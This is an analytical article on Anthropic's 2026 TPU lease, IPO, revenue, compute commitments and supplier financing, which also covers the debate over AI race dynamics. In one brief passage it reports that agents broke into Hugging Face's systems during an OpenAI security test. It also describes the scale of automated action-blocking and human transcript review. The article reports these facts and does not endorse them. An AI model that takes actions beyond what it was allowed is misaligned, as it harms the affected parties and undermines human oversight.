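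More agents also need more oversight. Anthropic's systems check each action before an agent carries it out, and in August they blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Other systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review about 50 of them. More TPUs can run more automated checks, but they don't add people to read the worst cases.

### Is Anthropic speeding up a race it calls dangerous?

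In September 2026, five months after the TPU announcement, Amodei called on leading AI developers to slow down together. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two main reasons, according to a Korean forum post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). The first was that AI systems across the industry had begun to build their successors. The second was that a group of agents had broken into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI security test. In a separate statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

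Critics see a contradiction between that call and Anthropic's purchases. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone and that it plays down the danger to investors. On this view, each large order of chips puts more pressure on rivals to order more, whatever the buyer says about safety.

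Anthropic has long argued that safety research needs a developer at the frontier, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models and researchers without those models can't study it. A leading developer can also show that safeguards work in a commercial product, and governments are more likely to listen to it. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace.

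This argument justifies building frontier models better than it justifies any particular amount of computing. Safety work used 6 percent of research computing in July, half as much as AI-driven research. Even if safety work needs fewer chips than training, Anthropic could have supported much more safety work without 3.5 additional gigawatts. The expansion makes sense mainly as a way to keep up with competitors, which the safety argument requires and the critics object to.

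In the short run, the deal mainly changes who gets the computing power. Broadcom's customers want more capacity than it expects to put into service by 2028, so if Anthropic had declined, Google or OpenAI would probably have taken most of the racks due in 2027. Over several years, critics have a stronger case that the deal speeds up the industry as a whole, because large orders persuade suppliers to build more factories and lenders to finance more racks.

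The lease would also make a slowdown expensive, since Anthropic owes about $25 billion a year in rent whether or not it trains new models. If an agreement limited research, Anthropic could switch TPU 8i racks from research to serving customers rather than leave them idle, as long as demand for its existing models were strong enough.

Anthropic has proposed ways to verify such limits. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Data centers are visible from satellites, and purchases of this size are recorded in contracts and loans. It's much harder to tell from outside whether a rack is being used to train a model or to serve customers. Anthropic therefore said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*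 that it planned to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

### Does the safety policy limit computing?

Anthropic's current safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, does not appear to tie any safeguard to growth in the company's total computing capacity. The first version, from 2023, required new safety tests whenever a model's "effective compute", a measure that also counts better algorithms, had grown fourfold. That rule applied to individual models and did not limit how many chips Anthropic could buy.

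The present policy places more emphasis on AI's effect on the pace of research. In the amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which would trigger additional safety requirements. More TPUs could help Anthropic reach that point sooner, but added computing power would not trigger the requirements by itself.

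Anthropic has also committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, with room for outside review. But it cautions in the same policy that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action by the industry. In its September proposals, the company discussed reserving computing for safety and limiting the share that AI research agents can use. It set no ceiling on its total capacity, so it could adopt both measures and still take delivery of all 3.5 gigawatts.

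## Can Anthropic's revenue support the commitment, and is the financing circular?

Anthropic can probably pay the rent on its TPU racks if its revenue at least doubles by 2028, but it would struggle if revenue stopped growing. The rent would take 37 percent of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 level, before Anthropic paid for buildings, electricity and all other suppliers. The financing is partly circular, because Google and Broadcom put money into a customer that spends it with them. But Google has offered at most a quarter of what Anthropic must spend on Google's cloud, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere.

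### Revenue, costs and cash

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Compute cost | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 billion | | | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | about 80% | | |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.0 billion (calculated) | about 45% | | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 130% | $3.3 billion (calculated) | 70% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | 48% |
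| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | nearly $10 billion | about 57% |

The revenue figures for the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from investor documents that Fortune (2026) described in August. The other figures in the 2025 column are based on PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), which puts 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, 12 times the 2024 total. The fourth-quarter figure is that annual total minus the other three quarters.

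Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026. One slower quarter is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, since growth also slowed to about 45 percent at the end of 2025 and then picked up. But this time the amount of revenue Anthropic added also fell, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent of revenue a year later, according to Zinner. According to the prospectus, the share fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had reserved in advance. The share rises when revenue grows more slowly than the reserved capacity, and it rose in the third quarter.

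Answering customers' requests is only a small part of this cost. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts it at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, or 15 percent of revenue. His figure of $9.7 billion for research computing can't be right, because Anthropic's whole compute bill for those months was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion is more likely the full research budget, including salaries.

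Anthropic's best-known revenue figures are run rates, which exceed reported revenue while a company is growing. The run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, roughly twice that year's revenue. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the run rate for May 2026 was $47 billion. That was a fair measure of sales at the time, since four times the second quarter's revenue is $46 billion. Four times the third quarter's revenue is $68 billion. A run rate doesn't guarantee the next year's sales, however, because most customers pay for what they use and can use less the next month.

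Anthropic has been close to breaking even on its operations. It made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue, in the third. The company attributes the loss mainly to the short-term computing it bought for $5.0 billion. If a long-term contract had supplied the same capacity for 12 percent less, Anthropic would have made a small operating profit.

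The headline losses are far larger. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, reported losses of more than $80 billion in 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reported a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

Amazon's notes create such a charge because they convert into a fixed number of Anthropic shares, about 1.84 billion, so Amazon's claim grows when the share price rises. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) valued the claim at $136.2 billion with a share price of $74 and at $152.8 billion with a price of $83. That $9 rise adds $16.6 billion to what Anthropic owes on paper but uses none of the cash it needs for rent. The charge still matters to stockholders, whose part of the company shrinks when the notes convert.

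Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its public offering. It also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, for a total of $117.6 billion before fees. It already had what Zinner calls substantial cash and investments, much of it from earlier share sales.

### Comparing the rent and the $895 billion with revenue

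The TPU lease costs an average of $25 billion a year. When Anthropic announced the deal in April, that was more than its annualised first-quarter revenue of $19 billion. By the third quarter, it was 37 percent of annualised revenue.

Anthropic's total compute commitments of about $895 billion are 13 times its annualised revenue. This ratio is of limited use because it compares one year of revenue with commitments that run for up to 20 years, and some of those commitments are much firmer than others.

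| Type of obligation | Example | What Anthropic has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase minimum | $276 billion to three cloud companies | all of it, even if it uses less |
| Lease not yet started | $321.4 billion at the end of June | rent, once the lessor delivers |
| Cancellable contract | up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX | the bills until its notice period ends |
| Estimate | $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs from 2028 to 2031 | depends on the capacity delivered and its price |

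Kahn reports that Anthropic has pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. That total adds the minimum purchases from the first three companies, which come to $269.4 billion in the October filing, to the maximum for SpaceX, $120.5 billion. It is therefore neither the least nor the most that Anthropic could pay the four companies.

Leases that haven't started can also be counted twice. The $321.4 billion probably includes at least part of the Broadcom rent, so adding the $125.2 billion to it would count some racks twice. Anthropic leaves the estimate for 2028 to 2031 out of its table of commitments, but some press totals include it.

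Leaving out the $213.8 billion that is conditional or that a party can terminate gives a stricter count of about $682 billion, or ten years of revenue at the third-quarter level. The amount Anthropic has to pay in a given year matters more than the total.

### Three cases for 2028

The first year with the full $25 billion of rent will be 2028 if all the racks arrive in 2027. The table compares that rent with three levels of revenue, none of which is a forecast.

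| Revenue in 2028, compared with the third quarter of 2026 | Amount | TPU rent | TPU rent, buildings and cloud minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $68 billion | 37% | 98% |
| Doubled | $136 billion | 18% | 49% |
| Quadrupled | $272 billion | 9% | 25% |

The last column adds about $7.5 billion to rent data center space for 3.5 gigawatts, at Lake Mariner and Hawesville rates, and $34 billion for the average yearly minimums at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. This brings the total to about $67 billion, excluding electricity, smaller suppliers, salaries and any spending above the minimums. The minimums may also be lower than average in the early years.

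If revenue stayed flat, these payments would leave Anthropic almost nothing for staff or its other suppliers. If revenue doubled, they would take 49 percent of it, close to the share Anthropic spent on all compute in the second quarter of 2026. So Anthropic's revenue needs to roughly double to keep its finances about as healthy as they are now.

Revenue has to grow by just under 10 percent a quarter to double by the middle of 2028, and by about 20 percent a quarter to quadruple. Even the higher rate is less than half that of the slow third quarter. The lease looks affordable by that comparison, but revenue could do worse than stay flat. If it fell by half, the TPU rent alone would take 74 percent of it.

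The table also leaves out the further 10 gigawatts that Hock Tan expects Anthropic to deploy in 2028. At the current lease price, that capacity would add $50 billion to $72 billion a year in rent. Anthropic could perhaps afford the April deal if its revenue doubled, but it would need much more growth to pay for the additional 10 gigawatts as well.

### Why critics are worried

Anthropic has to pay its suppliers for years, but most of its customers can leave at any time. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

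Competition could hurt Anthropic even if it lost no customers. If Anthropic had to cut its prices by a third and usage stayed the same, compute would rise from about 57 to about 86 percent of revenue. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors about falling prices, says it expects its growth rate to decline, and states that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

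In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer or lends to it, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. The supplier's rising sales look like strong demand, although it has funded part of that demand itself. Investors see the growth and put in more money, which pays for more orders. If the customer's own sales then disappoint, the supplier can lose both a buyer and the money it invested or lent.

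The three largest offers of supplier financing to Anthropic total up to $77 billion, according to figures from Forlini: up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing looks like "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies", presumably Anthropic and OpenAI. If both disappointed, their suppliers could not easily find other buyers of that size.

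### Where Google's money goes

Google's investment is a good example, because it goes to a customer that has to spend far more with Google.

1. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares.
2. In the same month, Anthropic signed its cloud contract with Google, which now has a minimum of $121.3 billion through July 2033.
3. Anthropic pays Google for computing, on average at least $16.5 billion a year. At that rate, it pays Google $10 billion in about seven months.
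4. Google records the payments as revenue. It also gains as a shareholder if investors value Anthropic more highly because it has more computing.

Anthropic pools its cash, so nobody can show that Google got back the same dollars it invested. But the investment makes it easier for Anthropic to pay its cloud bill.

Google offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Anthropic hadn't taken any of it by the end of June. Access depends on conditions in Anthropic's computing contracts with other companies and on revenue targets for the preceding 12 months, which Anthropic has met so far. If Anthropic misses those targets, Google can defer the part tied to them, so that part may be unavailable when Anthropic most needs it.

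Google may already have invested part of the $20 billion on offer. It had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, and any shares bought that way would reduce the offer by the same amount. Google bought shares in November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) notes that the purchase partly fulfilled investments it had already promised. The seven buyers' individual amounts aren't public, but if Google used its whole option, $10 billion of the offer remains.

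Google has invested or promised about $30 billion under the March agreement. That is a quarter of the minimum cloud commitment, so Anthropic has to get at least $91 billion from other sources. Google's money can speed up Anthropic's purchases but can't sustain them for long without other income.

### The case that the financing is sound

Most circular deals become dangerous when few people outside the circle want the product. But businesses bought $17.0 billion of Anthropic's services in one quarter, and the company paid high prices for short-term capacity because it had too few chips to meet demand.

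Some of those customers are also Anthropic's suppliers, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft all use Claude. How much they spend isn't public, but Sacra reports that customers outside the five largest generated 79 percent of third-quarter revenue. Even if the five largest were all suppliers, which is unlikely, they would account for only 21 percent, or $3.6 billion.

Sales through cloud marketplaces are a separate issue, because the cloud company is selling Claude to other customers. These sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48 percent in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic is therefore becoming somewhat less dependent on its suppliers for sales.

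Outside investors have also put in more than the seven suppliers, who contributed 22 percent of the $117.6 billion Anthropic raised in November. The public bought the rest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, reports institutional orders of about $400 billion for shares worth $81.3 billion. Real demand was probably lower, because investors often order more than they want when they expect shares to be rationed. Banks, insurers and credit funds are financing most of the racks.

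This counters the claim that suppliers have created artificial demand for their own products. It is less reassuring about whether Anthropic can pay, because outside money changes who would bear the losses in a default but doesn't change how likely a default is.

The fall in compute costs as a share of revenue is better evidence on that point, although the third quarter weakened it. The TPU deal may also help. SpaceX's contracts will cost Anthropic about $37 billion a year once all the capacity is running, while renting and housing the TPUs will cost about $33 billion a year before electricity. If Anthropic leaves SpaceX when the TPUs are ready, the new rent will mostly replace an existing bill. Anthropic would lose the SpaceX capacity, so this works best if it doesn't need both.

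Anthropic is also trying to make its revenue more predictable by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum and no right to cancel. Committed purchases total $10.8 billion, which is still far from enough to make its revenue predictable.

Makers of expensive equipment, such as aircraft and farm machinery, have long helped customers pay for it. The practice can go badly wrong. Around 2000, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent had lent heavily to new network companies, many of which went bankrupt. Anthropic is in a much stronger position than most of those network companies were, because it already has large sales and a great deal of cash. But like them, it has ordered equipment for demand that doesn't exist yet.

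On balance, the circular part of the financing isn't large enough to explain Anthropic's growth. The bigger concern is that it links the companies financially, so a cut in spending by Claude's customers would hurt Anthropic's revenue, Google's investment and Broadcom's orders at the same time.

### What Broadcom and Google gain and risk

Broadcom is the company most exposed to Anthropic. It forecasts AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028, and Anthropic should become its largest customer in 2027, according to KSL.

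Neither company has published Anthropic's share of that forecast. Mizuho's estimate of $42 billion from Anthropic in 2027 would be 37 percent of that year's total. Anthropic's share of electric power is larger, at about half of the gigawatts that Tan listed for all customers in both years. If Anthropic also accounted for half the revenue, it would bring Broadcom about $58 billion in 2027 and $115 billion in 2028.

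Broadcom could therefore lose more in future sales than on its guarantees, which expose it to at most $72.5 billion. If Anthropic took no chips in 2028, Broadcom would need another buyer for chips forecast to bring in about $115 billion. It could probably find one while chips are scarce, but not in a general slump.

Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom has to follow Nvidia in using its balance sheet to support customers. A supplier that refuses to offer such support may lose orders to one that does. Because Broadcom is paid on delivery, its sales in 2027 could be strong even if revenue from Anthropic's own customers isn't covering the cost of the machines.

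Google's position is safer. It earns cloud revenue, and it gains when Anthropic's shares rise. At the offering's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a stake at Google's cap of 14.99 percent would be worth about $225 billion. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose most of its stake's value and a large cloud customer, and would have to honour its data center guarantees. But it could use the TPUs and the buildings for its own products, and it would have one fewer competitor.

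Shareholders can't easily add up these risks from the companies' own reports. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings from 2026 and found 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships. Only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX, are named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. Google's investment and its cloud contract are not among them.

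### The public offering and the fall in AI shares

Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Trading began on 19 November, and the shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell 8.5 percent the next day, to about $89 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*).

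Much of that fall had little to do with Anthropic. Asian markets had dropped to their lowest level since April, and SoftBank, a large investor in AI, had lost 14.5 percent in a day. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) lists the reasons investors gave. They were unsure whether Nvidia would keep supporting the AI industry after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was forced out. They also feared that the Democrats' election victory would make data centers harder to approve. Harder approvals would affect the TPU deal directly, because Anthropic still needs sites for most of the chips.

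Three days later the explanation no longer fitted. Moadel (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* that AI shares surged on Huang's return while Anthropic's kept sliding, and points to the company's unusual governance and the supply of shares. The recovery in other AI shares didn't last. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported, and Xinhua described another drop in American shares on 4 December.

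The price of $83 a share was about 41 percent above the share price in Anthropic's private funding round in May. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the $1.5 trillion valuation was well below the $2 trillion some had expected. OpenAI has cut its target private valuation to $1.25 trillion.

Anthropic keeps the $117.6 billion it has raised even if its share price falls. That would pay the average TPU rent for almost five years, or the larger $67 billion annual bill for about 21 months, so Anthropic has time to adjust if growth disappoints in 2027. A long slump in the share price would matter more for the capacity it wants from 2028 on, because raising another $50 billion would mean selling about 600 million shares at $83 but a billion at $50.
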